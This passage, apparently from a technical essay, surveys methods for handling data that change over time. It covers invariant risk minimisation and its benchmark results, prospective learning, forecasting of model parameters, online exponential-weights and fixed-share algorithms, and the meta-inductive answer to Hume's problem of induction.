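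With several training environments, a common version called group DRO minimises the highest risk among them. This protects against any mixture of those environments, but it doesn't help with the coloured digits. The colour rule's worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape rule, so group DRO favours colour. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% in testing.

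Risk extrapolation gets its name from going beyond such mixtures. One version gives some environments negative weights. For the digits, eight times the first environment minus seven times the second gives a colour match of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, the same as in the test environment. The change from 80% to 90% showed which relation could vary, and the negative weight extends that change much further in the opposite direction.

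### Too few environments

The coloured digits have one misleading feature and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies what happens when there are more misleading features. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d "environmental" features have a relation that varies between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from the method and not from a small sample.

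When the observed input is a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution uses environmental features. Suppose there are two environmental features, the colour of a digit and the thickness of its lines. For label 1, their average values are 1 and 3 in one training environment and 3 and 1 in the other. For label 0 the signs reverse, and the noise is the same throughout. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum averages 4 for label 1 in both environments, so it passes the test for invariance. Using the sum also lowers the training risk. In a third environment, where the averages for label 1 are −1 and −3, the sum predicts the wrong label. Including that environment in training would have ruled out the sum.

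Each additional environment typically rules out one more such combination. A photograph can have thousands of environmental features, while most datasets have only a handful of environments.

Non-linear predictors can fail even more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only invariant features near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. When there are many environmental features, it differs from the best invariant predictor on only a tiny share of the training data, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. In a distant environment where the correlations have reversed strongly enough, it is wrong in at least about 97.5% of cases. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. Training may not find it, but the IRM objective does little to prevent that. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that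 the practical version of IRM can also miss invariances in very simple problems like those that motivated it.

### DomainBed and later comparisons

On real datasets, invariance methods did little better than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets in a test suite called DomainBed. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's tuning parameters and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

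Empirical risk minimisation averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The highest average was 67.2%, for a method that matches the means and covariances of features across domains. Empirical risk minimisation also beat the best previously published results on several datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

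They also found that λ and the other tuning parameters are hard to choose. On the coloured digits, with each environment taking a turn as the test, ordinary training averaged 52.0% accuracy and IRM 51.8% when the settings were chosen using held-out data from the training environments. When they were chosen using data from the test environment, the averages were 58.5% and 70.2%. Using colour improves accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours those that switch the invariance penalty off. A developer who doesn't yet have data from the future can't use the second method.

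Later work has mostly confirmed these results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent testing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested methods under changes in the relation between a record's source and its label. Invariance methods brought small gains that varied by dataset, and balancing the training sample worked better.

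Some newer methods beat ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training scored 83.8%, IRM 81.1% and the best method, GMoE, 87.3%. GMoE divides the work among specialised parts of a network, so its gain may not come from invariance. On sketches, which look least like photographs, it scored 76.7%, slightly below ordinary training's 77.1%.

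These datasets may also have become too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, does well on them without further training, possibly because its training data included similar pictures. There is less evidence for text generation. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) points out that researchers designed IRM, the variance penalty and DRO mainly for classifying images and tables.

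### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 methods on data that had drifted naturally over time, rather than on a change such as from photographs to sketches. The six tasks were to predict a student's gender from an American yearbook portrait, land use from a satellite image, a patient's readmission from hospital records, a patient's death from hospital records, the topic of a news story from its headline, and the field of a scientific preprint from its title. The models were trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, so the yearbook models, for example, learned from portraits taken before 1970.

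Invariance methods need separate environments, but time doesn't divide naturally into them. Yao and colleagues therefore treated overlapping windows of successive periods as environments. The table gives accuracy, except for hospital deaths, where it gives the probability, in per cent, that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | IRM, later years | Group DRO, later years |
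|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 39.1 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did better than ordinary training on two of the six tasks, but on both the gain was smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training. On satellite images and preprints, IRM scored about ten points lower than ordinary training. Updating a model on each period in turn, which favours recent data, reached 50.3% on preprints and beat both methods. IRM may have struggled partly because overlapping time windows share much of their data, which leaves little variation from which to learn what is stable.

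*Temporal Generalization* (2025) similarly found that none of the methods that average or extrapolate a model's parameters over time consistently did better than the most recent model. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) partly revises this conclusion. Its method, LoTiC, reduced error on yearbook portraits by 20.5% to 37.8% relative to the strongest alternative and came first in nine of ten settings on real data. However, LoTiC models how the data change, so its success supports forecasting more than invariance.

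### What has to be invariant

Relying on stable relations works only if some relation useful for prediction is stable. The digits have one by design, because shape predicts the label equally well in every environment. Real data may offer only weak ones. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) found that the most predictive features are often those that change most. Under some kinds of concept drift, no useful relation stays the same.

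The second requirement is that past variation reveals which relations are stable. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, neither penalty would have discouraged the model from relying on it. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because the parts follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this may introduce new misleading correlations and destroy the stable relation.

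Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable, because only later data can show whether the right relation stayed the same. The lender whose applicants all switched to Oxford shoes could have checked its records from every city and year. If shoes had predicted repayment equally well in all of them, an invariance method would have kept shoes as a stable feature. The relation stopped holding only when the lender began to use it, and no earlier environment included that change.

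## Forecasting how the data will change

Even when no useful relation between input and output stays the same, the changes may follow a pattern. Suppose the inputs are positive and negative numbers. On odd days the correct label is the sign of the number, and on even days it is the opposite sign. A fixed predictor that is right about a number on odd days is wrong about it on even days, so its long-run error is 50% however much data it learns from. Using one predictor on odd days and another on even days can eliminate the errors.

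De Silva and colleagues therefore argue that a learner should output a sequence of predictors, one for each future time, instead of a single predictor. They call this prospective learning. In an earlier paper, De Silva and colleagues contrast it with methods that adapt quickly to each new distribution. Those methods need at least one new example after every switch, whereas a learner that has worked out the schedule of switches needs none.

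### Prospective risk

Let h = (h₁, h₂, …) be a sequence of predictors, with hₛ used at time s. At time t, the learner chooses the whole sequence from the examples seen so far, written z≤t. The future loss of the sequence is its average loss over all later times:

Lₜ(h) = lim sup (τ → ∞) of (1/τ) Σ ℓ(hₛ(xₛ), yₛ), summed from s = t + 1 to t + τ.

If the average settles down, the lim sup is simply its limit. If the average keeps fluctuating, the lim sup is the highest level that it goes on approaching. The prospective risk is the expected future loss, given the past:

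Rₜ(h) = E[ Lₜ(h) | z≤t ].

The prospective Bayes risk is the lowest value that any learner could reach with the same past data:

Rₜ* = inf Rₜ(h), over all sequences h that depend only on z≤t.

In the example with signs, the prospective Bayes risk is zero, and every fixed predictor has a prospective risk of one half. Ignoring time adds less error when only part of the relation changes. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, equally often, and only the label of 0 flips from day to day. A fixed predictor can label −1 and 1 correctly every day and 0 correctly every other day, so its error rate is one in six.

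### Time as an input

Prospective empirical risk minimisation chooses the sequence of predictors with the lowest loss on past data. In practice, developers train one network that receives the time along with the usual input, so they don't have to store an endless list of predictors. They later give the network the time for which they want a prediction.

Raw time is a poor input because every future value is larger than any value in training. De Silva and colleagues instead use the sine and cosine of πt/i for i = 1 to 25, which repeat every 2, 4, 6, ..., 50 steps. The first cosine is −1 on odd days and +1 on even days, and the sign example requires no other information about time.

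The method provably converges under two assumptions. The theorem applies to a finite family of possible data sources and a sequence of hypothesis classes, H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ …, which grow as data accumulate.

- **The classes come to include good enough sequences.** The expected difference between the lowest prospective risk in Hₜ and the prospective Bayes risk falls to zero.
- **Past losses reveal future losses.** For each sequence, the learner estimates the future loss from the past. The largest error in these estimates, over all sequences in Hₜ, has an expected value that falls to zero.

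The estimate is the highest average loss over the first m steps, for any m between a slowly rising minimum and t. A sequence therefore scores well only if its average stayed low throughout that range. If the learner picks the sequence with the lowest estimate, from a class that grows slowly enough, then for any ε and δ there is a time after which

Rₜ(ĥ) − Rₜ* < ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

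where ĥ is the chosen sequence.

The assumption about past losses is more demanding. Suppose a pattern holds for 999 days and stops on day 1,000. A sequence with a perfect record on day 999 is about to fail. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees good results only after some unspecified time, possibly long after the pattern stops. If the source keeps changing in new ways, that time may never come.

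### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Some patterns can be forecast only a short way ahead. De Silva and colleagues give the example of a source with two states, 0 and 1, that stays in its current state with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9. The best guess for the next step is the opposite of the current state, which is wrong 10% of the time. For two steps ahead, the best guess is the current state, which is wrong 18% of the time. In general, the best guess for n steps ahead is wrong with probability

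(1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2,

which is 34% at five steps and 45% at ten. The prospective risk averages over an endless future, so even the best learner scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

A learner can still do useful work here if the near future matters more. De Silva and colleagues give the loss at n steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹, where the discount γ is below 1. The lowest possible risk is then

½ − 0.8(1 − γ) / [2(1 − 0.8γ)].

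With γ = 0.9, this is 0.5 − 0.08/0.56 = 0.357. The best constant guess, the opposite of the current state, scores 0.477. About four fifths of the forecaster's advantage over random guessing comes from the first five steps.

These forecasts depend on the current state, which the date alone doesn't reveal. In another experiment, a source of this kind determined which of two labelling rules applied to a set of images. A network given the time did no better than one trained on all past data without the time, even with a discount of 0.95.

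### Experiments

De Silva and colleagues tested the method on two collections of images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. They divided each collection's ten classes into four overlapping tasks and reused the same labels for different classes. For example, label 1 meant the first class in one task and the fourth class in another. The task changed every 10 steps, so the cycle repeated every 40 steps. Random guessing is wrong 74.2% of the time.

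They compared prospective learning with a network retrained on all past data without being given the time, and with two methods that update a network as examples arrive. The time-aware network's prospective risk fell steeply towards the Bayes risk as training data accumulated, while the other methods' risk remained far higher. In a simpler test, the label depended on the sign of a number, and the rule reversed every 20 steps. The time-aware network's error fell to zero, compared with 50% for random guessing.

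The comparison's design favours forecasting in two ways. To measure prospective risk, De Silva and colleagues froze each competing method's latest predictor and used it for all future steps, although two of the methods would normally keep updating. The sines and cosines also included one with a period of 40 steps, the length of the cycle in all three tests. Even so, details of the network mattered, and on CIFAR-10, attaching the time to the image instead of to a later layer raised the risk by almost 0.2.

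De Silva and colleagues also tested two language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B. Each prompt described a kind of random process and listed between 1 and 100 of its outcomes, and the model had to give the most likely next 20. Longer lists did not improve the results, even for a biased coin, where the best answer is to repeat the more common outcome 20 times. They did not consider the test conclusive, and much stronger models have since replaced both.

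Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, compared ways of representing time. Sines and cosines worked best when two tasks alternated. Powers of time (such as t, t² and t³) worked best when the inputs and the boundary between the classes moved steadily in one direction, but they did poorly on the alternating tasks. The developer therefore has to guess the general form of the change before the network can learn its details.

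Bai and colleagues also found that the method still works when examples are missing or when the number of examples varies from step to step. A network that could revisit its past data learned the alternating tasks from about 250 examples, while one that saw each example only once needed nearly ten times as many.

The last experiment in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* applied the idea to a simulated forager. Food alternated every 10 steps between two patches, three steps apart, and dwindled once a patch had opened. The best strategy is to leave while some food remains and reach the other patch as it opens. A standard reinforcement learner did not find this strategy, but a version that minimised prospective risk came closer, and adding the current time as an input made it nearly optimal. The paper presents all these results as preliminary. *Optimal control of the future via prospective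 learning with control* (2025) develops the theory for learners that act.

### Forecasting a model's parameters

In a related line of research, temporal domain generalisation, a learner trains on labelled data from several past dates and is tested on a later date from which it has no data at all. Many methods model how the best model's parameters change over time and extrapolate them to the later date. For example, if the best decision threshold was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in three successive years, a developer can expect 1.6 in the fourth and use that threshold before any new data arrive.

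Giving a network the date doesn't ensure that it learns a trend over time. *Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this using a set of yes-or-no features at dates 0, 1 and 2. One feature agrees with the label 60%, 70% and then 80% of the time. Another always agrees 60% of the time. Each of the others agrees 99% of the time at a single date and 50% at all other dates. An ordinary network can learn a separate rule for each date from the 99% features. It reached 99% accuracy in training and 49.5% at date 3.

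Their remedy, gradient interpolation, adds a second term to the loss. If F(x, t) is the network's output for input x at time t, and F′ is the rate at which the output changes with time, training minimises

ℓ(y, F(x, t)) + λ · max over |δ| < Δ of ℓ(y, F(x, t − δ) + δF′(x, t − δ)).

The added term takes the network's output for a nearby time, extends it in a straight line to the time of the example, and penalises the network if the result is wrong. The training procedure searches for the gap between the two times, δ, that makes this loss largest. Straight-line extension works well for a steady trend but poorly for sudden swings between separate rules.

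Gradient interpolation raised the accuracy at date 3 to 70.9%. A simpler penalty on all change over time gave only 47.4%, because it suppressed the useful trend along with the swings. A rule that used only the rising feature would have beaten both, with 90% accuracy, because that feature agrees with the label that often at date 3.

On a dataset about electricity demand, gradient interpolation reduced the error from 23.0% to 16.9%. Most of the gain came from making the network sensitive to time, which by itself reduced the error to 18.5%. A method that looks for features unaffected by time did better, with an error of 14.1%. Nasery and colleagues designed gradient interpolation for modest drift over the short interval before the next retraining.

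Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, forecast the parameters themselves, and do so for any later date. Their method fits a model to each past date and compresses each model's parameters into a short list of numbers, z. It then represents the movement of z as a sum of simple motions:

z(t) = Re Σₖ aₖ exp((σₖ + iωₖ)t).

Here aₖ is the size and direction of each motion, ωₖ is how fast it oscillates, and σₖ determines whether it grows or dies away. When ωₖ and σₖ are both 0, the motion is a constant. If t is in days, ωₖ = 2π/7 gives a weekly cycle.

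The method treats slow, lasting motions as predictable and fast or short-lived ones as mostly noise, and learns the boundary between them from the data. It forecasts by extrapolating the lasting motions to the target date, holding the others at their last observed values, and converting the result back into a full set of parameters. It penalizes lasting motions that grow, because exponential growth would soon overwhelm the forecast.

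Yu and colleagues report these error rates on data from evenly spaced dates:

| Dataset | All past data, no time | Latest date only | Gradient interpolation | FreKoo (earlier version) | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rotating half-moons | 22.4% | 14.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Rotating digits | 18.6% | 17.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Electricity demand | 23.0% | 25.8% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
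| Popularity of online news | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 31.1% |

The largest relative gains are on the half-moons and digits, which researchers rotated by a fixed angle at each step. The gains on news are small, and Nasery and colleagues had noted that this dataset drifts little. The drop in error on electricity demand is the best evidence in the table that forecasting can help with natural change, though the older version of the method did better there.

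A forecaster that is poorly matched to the data can do worse than no forecaster. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024) describes DRAIN as using a recurrent network to predict future parameters. DRAIN's error was 3.2% on the evenly spaced half-moons but 53.2% on another version with irregular dates. On that version, ordinary training on all past data had an error of 13.5%, and FreKoo++ had an error of 1.3%.

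Forecasting is also harder for large models, because it may require predicting billions of parameters. LoTiC, the method from *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, works with pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, it trained on half-moons at 15 angles, 18 degrees apart, and classified them at the next five angles with over 97% accuracy. None of those five angles appeared in training, so it had to continue the rotation rather than reuse an earlier solution.

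### Looking up recent answers

All these forecasts are fixed once training ends. If correct answers keep arriving after that, a system can use them without changing its parameters. In *Learning to Query History*, Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to look up relevant examples in a growing record of labelled cases.

The system stores a short numerical summary of each past case. When a new input arrives, one network turns it into several queries and scores the past cases by how well their summaries match the queries. The system samples a few cases using these scores, and a second network uses them with the new input to predict the label. Ordinary training can't pass an error signal back through a choice between separate cases, so Gammell and colleagues use a reinforcement learning technique that makes a selection more likely if it was followed by a low loss. The full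 record can stay on disk, so it can hold millions of cases.

In one test, the boundary between two classes rotated gradually through 180 degrees. The system trained on the first half of the period, and it lost less accuracy in the second half when it looked up recent cases.

They also tested it on Amazon reviews of electronics, training on reviews from before 2014. Ordinary classifiers remained accurate on later reviews, possibly because the model that converted the text into numbers had trained on recent text. Gammell and colleagues therefore created a shift by changing which reviews counted as positive, from those with more than three stars before 2014 to those with more than one star afterwards. Looking up only the labels of four past reviews improved accuracy after the change, but looking up their text as well did not. They suggest that the extra text obscured the useful signal from the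 labels.

This method learns to use a changing record, but it does not forecast what the record will contain. On the first day after the change, every label in the record still followed the old definition. The search matched reviews by text, not date, so the system could adapt only as new reviews replaced old ones in a window of 1.9 million reviews. Accuracy still fell on the later reviews, and Gammell and colleagues suggest that looking up history could make retraining less frequent but not unnecessary.

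### Which changes are predictable enough

The number of dates limits a forecast more than the number of examples does. A million examples from three dates provide only three points on a trend, and many curves can pass through them. In Nasery and colleagues' example, the network fitted all three dates almost perfectly, but what it learned did not hold at the fourth.

Cycles need a long record for the same reason. A quantity that rises from January to June could be following an upward trend or the seasons, and the two explanations lead to opposite forecasts for December. If the stages of a cycle are unrelated, a cycle of T steps amounts to T separate learning problems, each with 1/T of the data. De Silva and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to T. Their bound is very conservative. For a cycle of 20 steps, it takes at least 32,000 examples to guarantee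 an expected risk within 0.2 of the best possible, whereas Bai and colleagues' network learned such a cycle from about 250. That network was helped by a representation of time that included the right period.

Small errors in a cycle's length also accumulate. A forecaster that estimates a seven-day cycle at 7.1 days is off by half a cycle after 35 weeks, so it predicts peaks where the troughs are. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' error bound, an error in the estimated speeds of the lasting motions adds a term proportional to the time since the last training data, provided none of those motions grows. If any of them grows, the bound rises exponentially.

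An abrupt break, such as the alternating coin ceasing to alternate, is worse because it can't be foreseen even from a long and accurate record. FreKoo++ relies on the motions it found continuing. De Silva and colleagues conjecture in their earlier paper that some sequences of tasks are too complex to learn prospectively from any finite amount of data.

A developer who suspects a break can compare what a forecast saves with what it risks. Suppose it lowers the error by g while the pattern continues and raises it by c if the pattern has ended. Forecasting reduces the expected error if the probability that the pattern continues is above

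c/(g + c).

If g is 6 percentage points, about the gain from gradient interpolation on electricity demand, and c is 20 points, the pattern must have at least a 77% chance of continuing.

Forecasting is most promising for cycles the developer has observed many times and for steady trends over short horizons. It also suits changes that depend on a known current state, though that advantage can fade quickly, as in the two-state example. Most of the clearest successes so far involve patterns that researchers built into the data. The evidence on naturally changing data is mixed, but the later results for LoTiC and FreKoo++ are more encouraging than those in *Temporal Generalization*.

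The gain from forecasting also depends on how soon the correct labels arrive. When data drift slowly and labels come within hours, a recently retrained model is almost up to date, so forecasting adds little. A lender that waits two years to learn who has defaulted can gain much more, but it has to forecast two years ahead. It needs a trend that will stay steady for that long, or a cycle it has already seen many times.

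## Keeping up with the best available predictor

A forecast helps only if the pattern continues, and a developer often can't tell whether it will. Online methods assume nothing about how the data change. They combine a pool of predictors, such as a model retrained on last month's data, an invariant model and a seasonal forecast, according to each predictor's results so far. They guarantee only low regret, meaning a total loss not much higher than that of the best predictor in the pool.

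The simplest approach is to copy whichever predictor has the lowest loss so far. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that this often works well but can fail badly when the lead keeps changing. Suppose one rule always guesses 0, another always guesses 1, and the learner copies the leader, guessing 0 when they are tied. If the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the learner always copies the rule that is about to fail. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has made 1,000 mistakes and each rule has made 500.

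### Exponential weights

The standard remedy is to divide weight among all the predictors. The exponential-weights algorithm does this as follows for N predictors with losses between 0 and 1.

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. Predict the weighted average of the predictors' predictions.
3. When the correct answer arrives, multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that predictor's loss in the round.
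4. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

The learning rate η sets how quickly a predictor loses influence. Averaging works for losses such as absolute or squared error, for which the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. When a task doesn't allow averages, such as approving or rejecting a loan, the learner can instead pick one predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The guarantee then covers the expected loss, provided the outcome doesn't depend on the random pick.

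The two constant rules again serve as an example, with outcomes 0, 0, 1 and η = ln 2, so that each mistake halves a rule's weight. The learner predicts the probability of a 1, and its loss is the distance between that probability and the outcome.

| Round | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "always 1" | Predicted probability of 1 | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
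| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.80 |

The learner's total loss is 1.63. The better rule, "always 0", has a loss of 1, so the regret is 0.63. After the third round the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and the next prediction is 1/3.

The guarantee follows from tracking the total weight, which starts at N. Let L be the learner's total loss over T rounds and L* that of the best predictor. The total weight can't end below e^(−ηL*), because the best predictor alone still has that much. On the other hand, a lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that a round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Combining the two gives

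N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8) ≥ e^(−ηL*), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals

√((T/2) ln N).

With ten predictors, the regret is at most about 34 over 1,000 rounds and 107 over 10,000. The bound per round falls from 0.034 to 0.011, so the learner's average loss approaches that of the best predictor. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, where copying failed, exponential weights has a total loss of about 509 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 500 for each constant rule.

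Sterkenburg notes that no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound for every bounded convex loss, but some losses allow much better bounds. One is the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave to what happened. With η = 1, the total regret is at most ln N, or 2.3 for ten predictors, however many rounds there are. In this case the algorithm is the same as Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities for all the predictors.

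### Low regret in a poor pool

Low regret guarantees only that an algorithm does nearly as well as the best predictor in its pool. If every predictor in a pool of ten errs at least 40% of the time, the lowest error rate this guarantees over 1,000 rounds is 43%.

Suppose the pool for the coin that alternates daily contains only "always guess 0" and "repeat yesterday's outcome". The better of the two errs half the time, so low regret guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Adding the alternating rule raises the limit on regret from 19 to 23 mistakes per 1,000 days but lowers the best error rate in the pool from 50% to 20%. Extra predictors generally add little to the limit on regret, and even a million of them would raise it only to 83 mistakes over 1,000 rounds. The practical constraint is computation, since every predictor has to run in every round.

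The bound is looser when answers arrive late. If each answer arrives 24 rounds late, the learner can rotate through 25 copies of the algorithm, each handling every 25th round, which multiplies the bound by √25 = 5. A lender that reweights ten models monthly but waits two years to learn who has defaulted would have a bound of about 59 after 120 months. The largest possible loss over that time is 120, so the bound guarantees little.

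Regret also treats losses as interchangeable, so later successes can make up for any mistake. Because it compares predictors on the same data, it doesn't account for any effect the learner's predictions had on those data, as in the route-planner example.

### When the best predictor changes

Even in a good pool, the best fixed predictor can be a weak standard. Suppose the pool contains the two constant rules, and the coin shows 1 with probability 0.2 for a year and 0.8 for the next. Each rule makes about 365 mistakes in the 730 days. Exponential weights, tuned for that period, makes about 81 mistakes in the first year and 284 in the second. "Always 0" is ahead by about 219 mistakes at the end of the first year, and "always 1" takes almost the whole second year to catch up, so the learner mostly follows the wrong rule until then.

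The learner has about zero regret but is wrong half the time. Predicting the previous day's outcome each day would have led to about 234 mistakes, and switching rules on the right day would have led to about 146.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of predictors instead of a single one. If iₜ is the comparison predictor for round t, the dynamic regret is

Σₜ ℓₜ(learner) − Σₜ ℓₜ(iₜ).

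Exponential weights has a dynamic regret of about 365 − 146 = 219 against the sequence that switches on the right day. But no learner can keep dynamic regret low against every sequence. If the outcomes come from a fair coin, some sequence of the two constant rules is right every time, while every learner is wrong half the time on average. Useful guarantees therefore depend on the number of switches, k.

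Another standard is low regret on every interval. Over each stretch of rounds, the learner's loss must be close to that of the best fixed predictor for that stretch. Exponential weights fails this test in the second year, when it makes about 211 more mistakes than "always 1".

### Fixed share

The fixed-share algorithm adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, it rescales the weights to sum to 1, takes a fraction α from every predictor, and divides what it has collected equally among all N:

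wᵢ ← (1 − α)wᵢ + α/N.

No weight can then fall below α/N, so a predictor that starts doing well can regain influence quickly, however poor its earlier record.

Fixed share gives the same predictions as running exponential weights on every possible sequence of predictors, with less starting weight for sequences that switch more often. This makes it possible to work out what a switch costs. If the comparison sequence switches k times, and the developer sets α = k/(T − 1) and chooses the best η, the dynamic regret is at most

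√( (T/2) · [ (k + 1) ln N + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k ] ).

Each switch adds two terms to the bracket: ln N for identifying the new predictor, and about ln((T − 1)/k) + 1 for locating when the switch happens. The limits for ten predictors over 10,000 rounds are as follows.

| Switches | Limit on regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 272 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 533 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 981 | 0.098 |
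| 100 | 1,990 | 0.199 |

The first switch adds the most to the limit, and each later switch adds less than the one before. The limit per round falls to zero over time if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the best predictor changes every 100 rounds forever, the limit per round stays near 0.2.

For the coin that changes after a year, the formula gives a limit of 57. Fixed share therefore makes at most about 203 mistakes on average, or 28%, compared with 50% for exponential weights and 32% for repetition. Fixed share takes roughly a month to switch to the new rule.

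Fixed share also limits regret on intervals. When it is tuned for ten predictors and intervals of 1,000 rounds, its regret over any 1,000 consecutive rounds is at most about 71. That is about twice the limit for exponential weights over its first 1,000 rounds. The developer has to choose α in advance, which means guessing how often the best predictor will change, and a poor guess weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it.

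### An answer to Hume's problem

These guarantees hold for any sequence of data, so they may bear on an older question about extrapolation. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies induction, the practice of projecting past patterns onto the future. Logic can't justify it, because nature could change without contradiction, and neither can its past success, because expecting that success to continue is itself induction. The same circular reasoning would also support counter-induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to reverse, because counter-induction has failed so far and its own rule therefore predicts that it will now succeed.

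Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher, tried to show that induction would succeed if any method could. But a world too irregular for induction might contain a clairvoyant who predicts it perfectly. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2024) responds to this difficulty with meta-induction, which applies induction to methods instead of events. His preferred version is exponential weights. If the clairvoyant's predictions were available, meta-induction would soon follow them.

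His argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions and past record a person can observe. Its average loss approaches that of the best one, whatever happens.
2. Object-induction, which is induction about events, has so far had a better record than non-inductive methods such as guessing or clairvoyance.
3. People are therefore justified in favouring object-induction for now.

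The argument avoids circularity because its first premise is a theorem and its second is about the past. For m methods and n rounds, Schurz's limit on regret per round is 1.77 √(ln m / n), and it doesn't require fixing n in advance. With ten methods, this limits total regret over 1,000 rounds to 85, two and a half times the limit when the learner knows the number of rounds from the start. In a chaotic world, every method might fail, and meta-induction would only do about as well as the best of them, so the theorem doesn't show that meta-induction is reliable.

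### Which methods belong in the pool

The first premise can't cover every conceivable method. Schurz (2020) acknowledges in *Metainduction* that for any method, there is a possible world in which it always fails and another method predicts perfectly. He therefore restricts the claim to accessible methods, arguing that people can't use the others anyway.

But people keep inventing methods. Sterkenburg (2022), in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction*, argues that the first premise therefore needs a form of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) responds with a theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. Each new method starts with meta-induction's own record up to that point. If one method joins each round, the limit after 10,000 rounds is about 0.054 per round, but if the pool doubles each round,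 the limit never falls.

This reply seems adequate for methods that people actually invent one after another. It changes the guarantee's meaning, because regret against a new method counts only the rounds since that method was added. Meta-induction cannot use a good method before someone invents it.

The theorem also requires predictions that can be averaged. If a single learner can predict only 0 or 1, some sequence of outcomes will make it wrong every time, while either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would be right at least half the time. Choosing at random solves this only if the outcome doesn't depend on the choice. Schurz proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their predictions in proportion to the weights, so that seven out of ten predict 1 when methods predicting 1 have 70% of the weight. The group's average success is then close to optimal. Sterkenburg prefers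 to let a single learner state probabilities.

### Whether induction is ahead

We can compare the records of inductive methods only if we know which methods count as inductive. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that meta-induction offers no principled way to identify them. Schurz and a co-author had suggested borrowing a criterion from John Norton's material theory, in which local background facts determine whether an inference is good. Bakshi replies that the two approaches can disagree. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. Under Norton's theory, this was a good inference because an established principle about crystals supported it, but it lacked the long record of success that meta-induction relies on.

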